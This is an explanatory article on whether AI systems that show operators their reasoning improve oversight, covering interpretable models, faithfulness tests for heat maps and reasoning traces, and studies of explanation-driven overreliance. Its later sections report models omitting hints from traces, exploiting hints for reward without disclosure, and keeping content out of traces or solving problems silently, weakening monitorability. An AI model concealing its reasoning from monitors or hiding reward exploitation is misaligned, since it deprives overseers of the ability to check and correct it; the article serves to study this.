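# AI systems that show operators their reasoning: effects on oversight, and costs and savings in accuracy, data and energy

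## What it means for a system to show its reasoning

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems explain their recommendations to the person who has to act on them. Researchers call this field explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. It matters most where a person makes the final decision, such as a doctor considering a suggested diagnosis or an engineer responding to an alarm in a control room. That person is the *operator*, who receives a recommendation and can accept, change or reject it. Systems can show their reasoning in several quite different ways, which give the operator different things to check.

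### One recommendation, produced three ways

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a pump that moves cooling water through a factory is vibrating at 8 millimetres per second. Its bearing is at 78 °C, and its discharge pressure is 12% below normal. A recommendation to shut down the pump appears on the operator's screen.

Suppose first that a small points score produced it.

| Condition | Points | This afternoon |
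|---|---|---|
| Vibration above 7 mm/s | 3 | 3 |
| Bearing above 90 °C | 2 | 0 |
| Discharge pressure more than 10% below normal | 1 | 1 |
| **Total (shut down at 4 or more)** | | **4** |

The operator can redo the sum and check the gauges. More usefully, she can correct the score for something it leaves out. If she opened a second delivery line an hour ago, the extra flow would lower the discharge pressure of even a healthy pump, but the score has no entry for open lines. She can remove the point for low pressure, which leaves 3, and has a reason to keep the pump running while she watches the vibration. The score can still be wrong even if she understands every step, because she has to trust the table it is based on. She can't tell from the score why vibration earns three points, why the cutoff is 7 rather than 9, or whether past failures support these choices.

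Now suppose that a neural network, trained on years of recordings from two hundred sensors, puts the chance of failure at 0.91. It calculates that figure using millions of numerical weights, and nobody can follow the computation. A separate program therefore varies the inputs a little, records how the output changes, and ranks the readings by how much they mattered, with vibration first, then discharge pressure, then motor current. The operator can confirm that the vibration is high and the pressure low, but she cannot use the ranking to subtract the effect of the pressure drop from the 0.91, because the network may combine pressure with a hundred other readings. She could run the network again with a normal pressure typed in, but the new result would be no better explained than the old one. She also now has to trust both the network and the program that produced the ranking.

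Finally, suppose that a language model receives the same readings along with the maintenance log, and writes a paragraph before its answer. It writes that vibration has climbed since morning and pressure has fallen, that together these suggest a damaged impeller, and that a planned stop costs less than a breakdown. This is the easiest of the three explanations to read. The operator can check each statement against the gauges and judge the engineering, and she may notice that the paragraph leaves out the second delivery line. But she cannot see whether the paragraph had anything to do with the recommendation. Perhaps the log held a supervisor's note asking for the pump to be off by the weekend, and the model would have recommended a shutdown whatever the gauges showed. In that case, she could correct the argument about the impeller without addressing the real cause of the recommendation.

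### The terms

The points score is an *inherently interpretable model*, meaning that its computation is simple or structured enough for a person to follow without a separate explanation. Algorithms can also produce such models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that an algorithm extracted from criminal records. The entire model is a rule that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

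An *opaque model* is one whose computation a person cannot follow. This may be because of its size or form, as with the neural network, but Rudin also counts models that a company keeps secret. The pump's points score would be opaque to an operator if the supplier refused to disclose the table.

The ranking of influential inputs is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of an opaque model's output produced by a separate procedure after the model is trained. The language model's paragraph is a *reasoning trace*, the text the model writes on the way to its answer. Either account may sound plausible without being *faithful*, which means reporting what determined the output. This is hardly a concern for the points score, because the output is computed by adding up the points shown.

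Faithfulness is easy to confuse with agreement. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and makes no use of race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data. A second model, built to explain the first, could therefore reproduce most of its predictions from race and print that someone will be arrested "because they are black". The outputs would match and the account would be false. (Rudin's larger argument is that high-stakes decisions should not rest on explained opaque models at all.)

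How simple is simple enough? Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga's group offer an exact test. In Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), a model *m* is interpretable to a user if the user, starting from the same inputs, reaches the same results. Write *h* for the user's own inference and *τ* for the translation from the model's variables into the user's terms. The condition is then

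*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*)) for every input *x*.

For a model to be interpretable to a user, its result, once translated into the user's terms, must match what the user would have concluded from the translated inputs. Interpretability therefore depends on the user, since a table that a pump engineer can follow may mean nothing to a new recruit. It also comes in degrees, because the two conclusions may match for some inputs but not others.

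Checking a model case by case is practical only when it has few cases. The pump score has three yes-or-no conditions, which give eight possible cases. An operator can go through them in a few minutes and will find that three call for a shutdown, all three with high vibration. A model with a hundred yes-or-no inputs has 2^100 cases, about 10^30.

Barbiero and colleagues describe a solution that reduces the inputs to a small number of concepts the user already understands. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts these named concepts, then computes its output from them alone. In their notation, the model splits into P(C | X), the step from raw input X to concepts C, and P(Y | C), the step from concepts to output Y. For the pump, a network might turn the raw vibration signal into probabilities for "worn bearing", "misaligned shaft" and "vapour bubbles in the water", and a short formula would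 turn those three numbers into advice. An operator who fitted a new bearing yesterday could set "worn bearing" to zero and see what the advice becomes. However, the operator still can't see how the network gets from the signal to "worn bearing".

*Neuro-symbolic systems* join learned neural networks to explicit symbols, rules or a planner, and often have a similar division between readable and unreadable parts. A network might detect a worn bearing in a pump, and a written rule might then require the standby pump to start before the damaged one stops. The operator can read and dispute the rule, but she can't check how the network detected the wear unless the designers have made that part readable too.

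### The whole model and the single output

An operator may want to know how a system decides about pumps in general, or why it picked out this pump this afternoon. The points table shows the first in its list of conditions and the second in its last column. The network's ranking covers only one output, and tomorrow's ranking may be quite different. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha list questions users would like to ask a system. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" concern one output. "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?" concern the whole model, and explanations of single cases, however many, don't fully answer them.

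Seeing the whole model can expose mistakes that no single case would reveal. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*, Rudin recalls building a model for New York's power company to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. The model depended on the number of neutral cables. The company's staff objected that neutral cables did not belong in it, and their objection led to the discovery of a flaw in the database. This is one developer's recollection, and the staff could examine the model without time pressure, unlike an operator responding to an alarm.

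### Oversight as four outcomes

*Oversight* is the operator's ability to notice and correct the system's wrong recommendations while keeping the right ones. Each recommendation can end in four ways.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | *Underreliance* |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | *Overreliance* | Correct rejection |

An operator's success rate can stay the same while the kinds of errors she makes change. If a system makes 100 recommendations to run or stop a pump and 80 are right, an operator who accepts them all makes 80 correct decisions and 20 errors of overreliance. If explanations lead her to reject 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations but also 12 of the right ones, she still makes 80 correct decisions. Whether she has become a better supervisor depends on what a needless stop costs compared with a wrecked pump.

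Acceptance alone is an even poorer guide to oversight. Darlington's *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* reports that empirical research has found users more likely to follow an expert system's recommendations when it can explain them. The additional acceptance could be correct acceptance or overreliance. It may please a designer who wants people to use the product, but it isn't evidence about oversight until someone separates the right advice from the wrong.

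### From MYCIN to the present revival

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections by applying rules that its builders had collected from specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program explained its reasoning. As it ran, it recorded in a tree every goal it pursued and every rule it tried. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that linked the question to the goal above it. The printout showed that the organism was already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and that if the infection had also begun outside hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. Typing WHY again moved the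 explanation one level up the tree. Typing HOW moved it down, to the rule or the doctor's own earlier entry that had established a fact. A separate component answered general questions, such as which drugs the program would consider for *E. coli*. These explanations were faithful, because the printed rules were the ones the program had run, but shallow, because they didn't show the doctor why a rule should be believed. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a study of MYCIN's rules, argues that such rules condense underlying models of disease, and that only an appeal to that deeper knowledge can support them.

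Rule-based programs also proved brittle outside well-defined problems, and models that learned from data replaced them. These models performed far better but were mostly opaque. In response, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year explainable AI programme in May 2017. Gunning and Aha define its goal as systems that can explain their rationale, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Eleven teams developed three kinds of technique: neural networks modified to learn more explainable features, models with a readable structure from the start, and procedures that infer an approximate readable model from an opaque one's behaviour. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA also held that no automatic score could determine whether an explanation worked. Its evaluation plan called for experiments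 comparing people who receive full explanations, partial ones or none, with a conventional opaque system as a further control. Some researchers have since returned to explicit rules, now combined with neural networks.

Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, an announcement of 16 November 2026, describes a neuro-symbolic system for factories. A team led by the industrial engineer Soundar Kumara is building it with money from the US Department of Energy. The two trial cases are weld inspection at a Pennsylvania manufacturer and the rebalancing of an assembly line at General Motors. In the welding case, a neural network detects defects in images of welds, and a knowledge graph, which stores expert knowledge as linked facts, connects each defect with its likely causes. If the network finds porosity (small gas holes in the metal), the system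 can follow a link to excessive travel speed and suggest an adjustment, which the welder checks. Engineers can add rules as they learn them, and operators can override the system.

This is a plan, and Penn State gives no results, such as error rates or a comparison of inspectors with and without the explanations. The links in the graph would explain the step from porosity to travel speed but not how the network found porosity, so an inspector who doubts that finding would still have to look at the weld. The team plans to have the shops' energy use measured before and after its tools arrive, but that total could fall even if the AI itself used a lot of energy.

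### What European law expects

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these expectations law. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not require an inherently interpretable model, and it requires information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override the output and stop the system safely. Under *Article 86*, a person seriously affected by a decision can obtain from the deployer an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*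 (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 14 along with the other core duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Article 86 kept its date of 2 August 2026, but its effect until the postponed rules apply is uncertain because they include the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Some pump advisers would fall outside these duties, because under the amended rules a system meant solely to optimise performance is not a safety component.

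### The two claims

Advocates of systems that show their reasoning claim that operators who can see the reasons supervise better, catching more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones. This can happen only if the displayed reasons are relevant to the system's errors and a busy operator notices the problem and acts on it. Article 14 is based on the assumption that people can do this, but whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

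The other claim is about resources. Engineers have long assumed that a readable model must be less accurate than the best opaque model, or need more data or computing power, a disadvantage called the *interpretability cost*. Advocates of explicit structure reply that there is often no such disadvantage and that a readable model sometimes does better. A system that starts with the rules of its domain does not have to learn them from examples, which should improve its *data efficiency* (how few training examples it needs to reach a given level of performance) and cut its energy use. Researchers at Tufts University have tried to show this with a robot. Computing needs depend heavily on the kind of system. The pump's points score needs almost no computing power, while a language model that writes out a page of reasons before it answers uses more than it would if it answered at once.

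## Tests of whether the displayed reasoning is the reasoning used

An explanation can sound plausible without being faithful, so researchers test faithfulness by changing something and checking whether the output and the explanation change together as they should.

Testers can change the input. If the ranking for the pump puts vibration first, entering a normal vibration reading should change the network's 0.91 substantially. They can also scramble the model's weights or edit its internal activity, and a faithful explanation should then change too. Or they can change the stated reason, for instance by deleting a language model's paragraph before it answers, to see whether the answer stays the same. Looking inside a network without changing anything gives weaker evidence than any of these tests, because a network might hold the pump's age in its activity without using it. Barez, Wu and colleagues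 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, urge caution about what people conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

The usual post-hoc explanation for an image classifier is a heat map (or saliency map), which colours each pixel by its supposed influence on the output. If the network labels a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the bird, the explanation looks convincing.

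*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tested maps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its output. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down, and redrew the map at each stage. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map of its reasons should no longer look like the original. Some methods passed, including the simplest one, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Others, such as guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same map for the randomised network as for the trained one. Those methods behaved much like edge detectors, which trace outlines in any photograph without a model. People had been judging the maps by eye, so they could mistake a bird's outline for the network's reason for identifying a bird.

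Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that the test has weaknesses. A map of pure noise passes easily because it changes completely every time. When the upper layers are randomised, strong signals from the untouched lower layers still tend to dominate the output, so even a faithful map may keep some of its shape. The test can identify a method that ignores the model, but it is a poor way to rank other methods.

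Two methods can also disagree about one prediction without either being wrong. Suppose a network predicts a 0.9 chance of pump failure if vibration is high, pressure is low, or both, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. Suppose also that both signs are present.

| How the method assigns influence | Vibration | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one reading and leave the other abnormal | 0 | 0 |
| Start from a healthy pump and make one reading abnormal | 0.8 | 0.8 |
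| Add the abnormal readings in both possible orders and average the changes (the Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three rows describe the network correctly, but an operator who saw only the first would conclude that neither reading mattered, even though together they account for the whole alarm. The result also depends on what the pump is compared with. In an old factory where most pumps run at low pressure, comparing this pump with a typical one gives 0.9 for both, which leaves no difference to explain. A ranking is therefore of little use to an operator who doesn't know what it measures and which comparison it uses.

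### Concept scores that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model computes its output only from scores for named concepts, which should avoid these problems, but the scores can carry other information. A score can usually take any value between 0 and 1, so the network can use the exact value to pass along information unrelated to the concept. Researchers call this *leakage*.

Suppose a worn bearing can wait until the next service unless the pump's inlet filter is also blocked. The designers listed "worn bearing" as a concept but forgot the blocked filter. The network can still detect a blocked filter from the vibration signal, and training pushes it to encode that information in its only score, the one for "worn bearing".

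| Bearing | Inlet filter | Displayed score for "worn bearing" | Advice (stop above 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn | Clear | 0.80 | Keep running |
| Worn | Blocked | 0.90 | Stop |

If 60 of 100 pumps with worn bearings have clear filters and 40 have blocked ones, the model advises correctly on all 100. Its explanation is still wrong, because the difference between scores of 0.80 and 0.90 reflects only the state of the filter. For example, an operator might use the display as its designers intended by opening a pump with a clear filter, confirming that the bearing is worn, and correcting the score from 0.80 to 1.00. The advice then switches to "stop", which is worse than the original advice, even though her correction is accurate.

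*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies reporting that leakage is a particular problem when designers train the concept network and the final formula together, or one after the other on the same continuous scores. An older remedy is to round every concept to yes or no and train the two parts separately. This prevents most leakage but makes the system considerably less accurate. In the pump example, all 100 worn bearings would get the same score and therefore the same advice, which would be right for at most 60 of them. Designers could instead add the missing concept, if they knew what it was. Some recent systems learn extra concepts automatically and translate them into words, but the explanation is then accurate only if the translation is.

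Cagliyan and colleagues propose replacing the scores with ordinary language. A ready-made model that handles both images and text writes several captions for each picture, describing colour, shape, pattern and parts. A filter removes category names so that the captions can't simply state the answer. A second network then predicts the category from the captions alone. The captioning model is not adjusted during training, so it can't learn to hide extra information in the captions for the second network to use.

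This blocks the usual route for leakage, but the captions may be wrong, and the classifier that reads them is itself an opaque network. To find out which phrases mattered, Cagliyan and colleagues erase a phrase and measure how far the category's score falls. This is again a post-hoc explanation, although it is based on an intervention. The same caution applies to language models such as Steerling-8B. Their outputs split exactly into contributions from concepts, but a concept's name can still be misleading.

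### Planting a hint

Reasoning traces are harder to test because prose has no scores to adjust. The most common method is to add something likely to change the model's answer and check whether it appears in the trace. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the trace refers to the professor.

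Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises it. The researchers added six types of hint to questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning traces mentioned it 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so length did not indicate a full account. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

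Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of those runs in which the displayed reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was 53.9% when the hint was somebody's opinion.

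The rates vary too much to support a general claim that language models hide their reasons, or that they disclose them. They also depend on how researchers decide what counts as mentioning a hint. Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in the form of opinions, some of the classifiers agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance.

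Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Many products show users only the answer or a summary and hide the trace. An operator using one of these products would miss most of the acknowledgements the model had written.

### When an omission makes a trace misleading

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test does not distinguish a false trace from an incomplete one. A language model spreads its computation over billions of numerical operations, so any paragraph about it must leave most of them out. They ran the hint test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of the traces failed. They then put the failed traces through other tests.

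In one test, researchers replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had influenced it. In many settings this happened with more than 20% of the traces that had failed the hint test, and in one setting with 60%. In another test, they adjusted a model's weights to make it unlearn one step of its written reasoning at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the three models, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

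They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the trace. Write *p*(question, trace) for the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Let *x* be the plain question and *c* the trace it produces, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the question and trace when the hint is present. Averaged over many questions,

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

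The first formula gives the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the old trace. The second gives the indirect effect by removing the hint but keeping the trace written under its influence. If *p* starts at 0.10 and rises to 0.35 with the hint alone and to 0.40 with the new trace alone, the direct effect is 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.30. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every small model and set of questions, even though none of these traces mentioned the professor. So the traces influenced the answers and were not just added after the model had settled on them.

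This is a good reply to the claim that traces have nothing to do with answers, but it is less reassuring for an operator. Suppose the supervisor's note in the pump example leads the model to write its argument about a damaged impeller, and that argument then helps produce the recommendation. The trace affects the answer, but the operator who reads it never learns of the note. That omission matters for oversight whether or not it is called unfaithful.

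Zaman and Srivastava also found that a model often mentions a hint if given more attempts. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 traces would mention the professor was close to 90%, but for the other two it stayed below 50%. Extra attempts barely helped with hints hidden in formatting or metadata. Operators normally see only one trace. The automatic judge that decided whether a trace mentioned the hint was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it caught only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava's conclusions held when they repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on traces that contained no words from the hint.

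### Reasoning that never reaches the page

All these experiments study what a model has written, but by late 2026 the more pressing concern was how much a model could do without writing. That December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than expected, according to the accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

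Monitorability is broader than faithfulness. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A trace could omit a great deal and still reveal a serious problem.

AISI's clearest result comes from mathematics problems that models had to solve without any written working. Its researchers rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their traces when told to, though they struggled to do so throughout very long ones. AISI tested this only with explicit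 instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. The ability had improved quickly since an earlier study, in which OpenAI judged it unlikely to pose a major risk for the time being.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models get better at solving problems silently as they get better at predicting text in the first stage of training. Some changes to a model's architecture also help. A model's control over its trace can grow with later training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and with training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. The growth in silent problem-solving is harder to address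 because developers want better text prediction from the first stage of training. More of a model's reasoning can therefore disappear from view without anyone intending to hide it.

One response is to read the network's internal activity directly. For years Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but this proved difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a shift towards safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, describes a similar shift that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

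Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring of models' internal activity, because models may do more of their thinking without showing it in their written reasoning. But a translation of that activity is itself a post-hoc explanation, and a fluent translation may be wrong, just as a sharp heat map may be. Researchers have to test the translation by changing the activity and checking whether the text changes to match.

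### What an imperfect trace is worth

In almost every setting that OpenAI studied in an earlier evaluation, monitors that read a model's trace still did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning at length could sometimes match a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, but this took more computing power and hence more energy.

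Long traces help because a model has to write out its working when a problem is too hard to solve silently, and a person or another program can then read it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that takes long reasoning to carry out. However, its mathematics results suggest that this protection covers less than it used to, because the strongest models no longer have to write out their working for problems that would take a student 20 minutes.

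A worrying statement in a trace is also stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose an irrelevant note drives 100 of every 1,000 recommendations, and the trace mentions the note in 40% of those cases and never mentions it falsely. The operator learns of 40 bad recommendations that she might otherwise have accepted. But 60 of the remaining 960 are also bad, so a trace that doesn't mention the note lowers her risk only from 10% to about 6%. If the model's traces mentioned the note in 90% of those cases, the risk would fall to about 1%. Mention rates of 40% and 90% are close to the lowest and highest that Young measured, though on quiz questions rather than pumps. An operator has good reason to act on a worrying statement, but how far a clean trace should reassure her depends on the model's mention rate, which she is unlikely to know. A well-written trace may reassure her anyway, since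 persuasive text can affect people whether or not it is true.

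## Laboratory experiments on people who receive explanations

Whether an explanation improves oversight depends partly on the operator, who may ignore a faithful explanation or believe a false one. To test this, researchers give people decisions with known answers, show explanations to some of them, and compare how many mistakes each group makes. Most participants are online workers or students. Researchers often script the AI's answers to control how often it is wrong.

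### Which groups to compare

The standard experiment randomly assigns people to three groups that decide the same cases. One group decides alone, the second also sees an AI's advice, and the third sees the same advice with an explanation.

| Group | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 65% |
| Person with advice | 75% |
| Person with advice and explanation | 76% |

Only a comparison between the group that received advice alone and the group that received advice with explanations isolates the effect of the explanations, because nothing else differs between them. That effect was one point. The supplier could truthfully advertise that people using its explainable AI did 11 points better than people working alone, but ten of those points came from the advice, and people would have gained them without explanations.

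An experiment that reports only average accuracy over all cases can mislead, because the average can rise while people become worse at catching the AI's errors. To measure oversight, researchers have to score people's decisions separately for right and wrong advice, but many do not do this.

### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools the results of 33 such studies from 27 articles (XAI is short for explainable AI). In every study, people chose between fixed options and were scored on the share of choices they got right. To compare results across different tasks, Haag divided the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average.

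| Advice with explanation, compared with | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Advice alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Advice alone, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The comparison with no support involved about 4,600 participants, and the comparison with advice alone about 7,700. Most of the benefit comes from the advice.

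An effect of 0.09 standard deviations is very small. If about two-thirds of people score between 60% and 80% on a task, the standard deviation is roughly 10 percentage points, so explanations add 0.9 points, or about one extra correct decision in 110. A randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this difference. Most experiments are far smaller, which helps explain why single studies have reported gains, losses and no effect.

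The true effect may be smaller still. Haag rated each study for flaws such as unclear randomisation, dropping participants after the fact and selective reporting. The 17 studies with a low risk of bias showed an effect of 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect was 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in the four with a high risk. Without those four, the pooled estimate falls to 0.07 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Haag's ratings were lenient in one respect, because a study could count as low-risk if its only fault was that it had no analysis plan registered in advance.

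The type of explanation made no clear difference. Rankings of influential inputs, like the one for the pump, had an effect of 0.11, similar past examples 0.07, and counterfactuals, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output, −0.02. Only the effect of rankings was statistically significant by itself, but the differences between the types could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters instead. This is plausible, but few of the studies measured fit, so these data can't confirm it.

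Most of the studies behind Haag's estimate used post-hoc explanations, so it provides little evidence about inherently interpretable models such as the points score. The estimate also combines cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so it doesn't show the effect in each.

### When the AI is wrong

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 15 prescription questions, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each question described a patient and listed five drugs, one of which was correct. The student divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely each seemed to be correct, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Half the students also read an explanation of the advice. For a 68-year-old man with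 a past heart attack, for example, the explanation compared his blood results with recommended targets and then gave reasons for choosing atorvastatin over fenofibrate.

GPT-4o answered 73.4% of the questions in the test bank correctly, while the students had averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test without help. Khanna and colleagues defined accuracy as the share of points a student finally gave to the correct drug.

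| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Advice and explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Effect of the explanation | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

The net effect depends on how often each situation occurs:

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points.

Explanations therefore raised average accuracy. They would stop doing so if the AI were right with probability *p*, where

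*p* × 6.3 = (1 − *p*) × 4.9, which gives *p* = 4.9 / 11.2, or about 44%.

Almost any system worth installing would be right more often than that. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same two effects would give a net gain of 5.2 points. Both calculations assume that the effects stay the same as the AI improves, which nobody has shown. On that assumption, the average benefit of explanations rises as the AI becomes more accurate, even though they do just as much harm each time it errs.

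Out of 1,000 questions, the AI would be right on 734 and wrong on 266. Where the AI is right, explanations would add the equivalent of 46 correct answers. Where it is wrong, the students would answer about 38 questions correctly without explanations and only about 25 with them. Explanations would therefore help them get 33 more answers right in total, but they would catch a third fewer of the AI's mistakes. The explanations do more harm than good if following a wrong recommendation is more than about 3.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

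The explanations did the most harm to the students best placed to catch an error, those whose own first answer was correct. When the AI then gave wrong advice, these students kept 35.7% of their points on the correct drug if they saw the advice alone, but only 21.3% if they also read the reasons. Explanations helped most when students started with a wrong answer and received right advice. Those students gave 74.6% of their points to the correct drug without reasons and 88.4% with them.

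The students were answering examination questions, so those who doubted the advice could not examine a patient or look anything up. Practising doctors might resist bad advice better because they know more, but they might also start with more correct answers that bad advice could lead them to change.

### Fluent narratives

In an online study in the United States, people judging more familiar matters also relied more on wrong advice when it came with reasons. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a pupil would pass a course. GPT-4o predicted each case and was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read a short narrative explanation in a neutral, persuasive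 or extremely persuasive style.

Accuracy hardly differed between the four groups, but how often people followed the AI did. Those who read neutral narratives followed it significantly more often than those who saw the prediction alone, and the persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect. Extremely persuasive narratives had less effect, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues also separated right predictions from wrong ones and found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong ones. They had not planned that analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it is consistent with the medical students' answers.

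The medical students, however, gained more from right advice than they lost from wrong advice, while the participants in this experiment gained nothing overall. This may be because the medical explanations contained facts a student might not know, such as the recommended level for a blood fat. A narrative about a pupil's study time and parents' education mostly repeats what is already on the screen.

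### A simple model in full view

Both of those experiments used language models, whose stated reasons may not be the real reasons for their answers. Advocates of inherently interpretable models could reply that people would do better with a model whose workings they can see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

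The model predicted an apartment's price by multiplying each feature by a fixed amount and adding up the results. Some participants saw this formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight, but chose the coefficients and apartments so that the predictions were the same in nearly every case. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

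Participants who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. This version was the most interpretable by the test of Barbiero and colleagues, under which a user understands a model if she can reach its results herself. Yet these participants followed the model's good predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

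Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested how people responded to the model's mistakes. They included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who saw the formula could have worked out that the two extra bathrooms had added $700,000, but they corrected the price less than people who didn't see it. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

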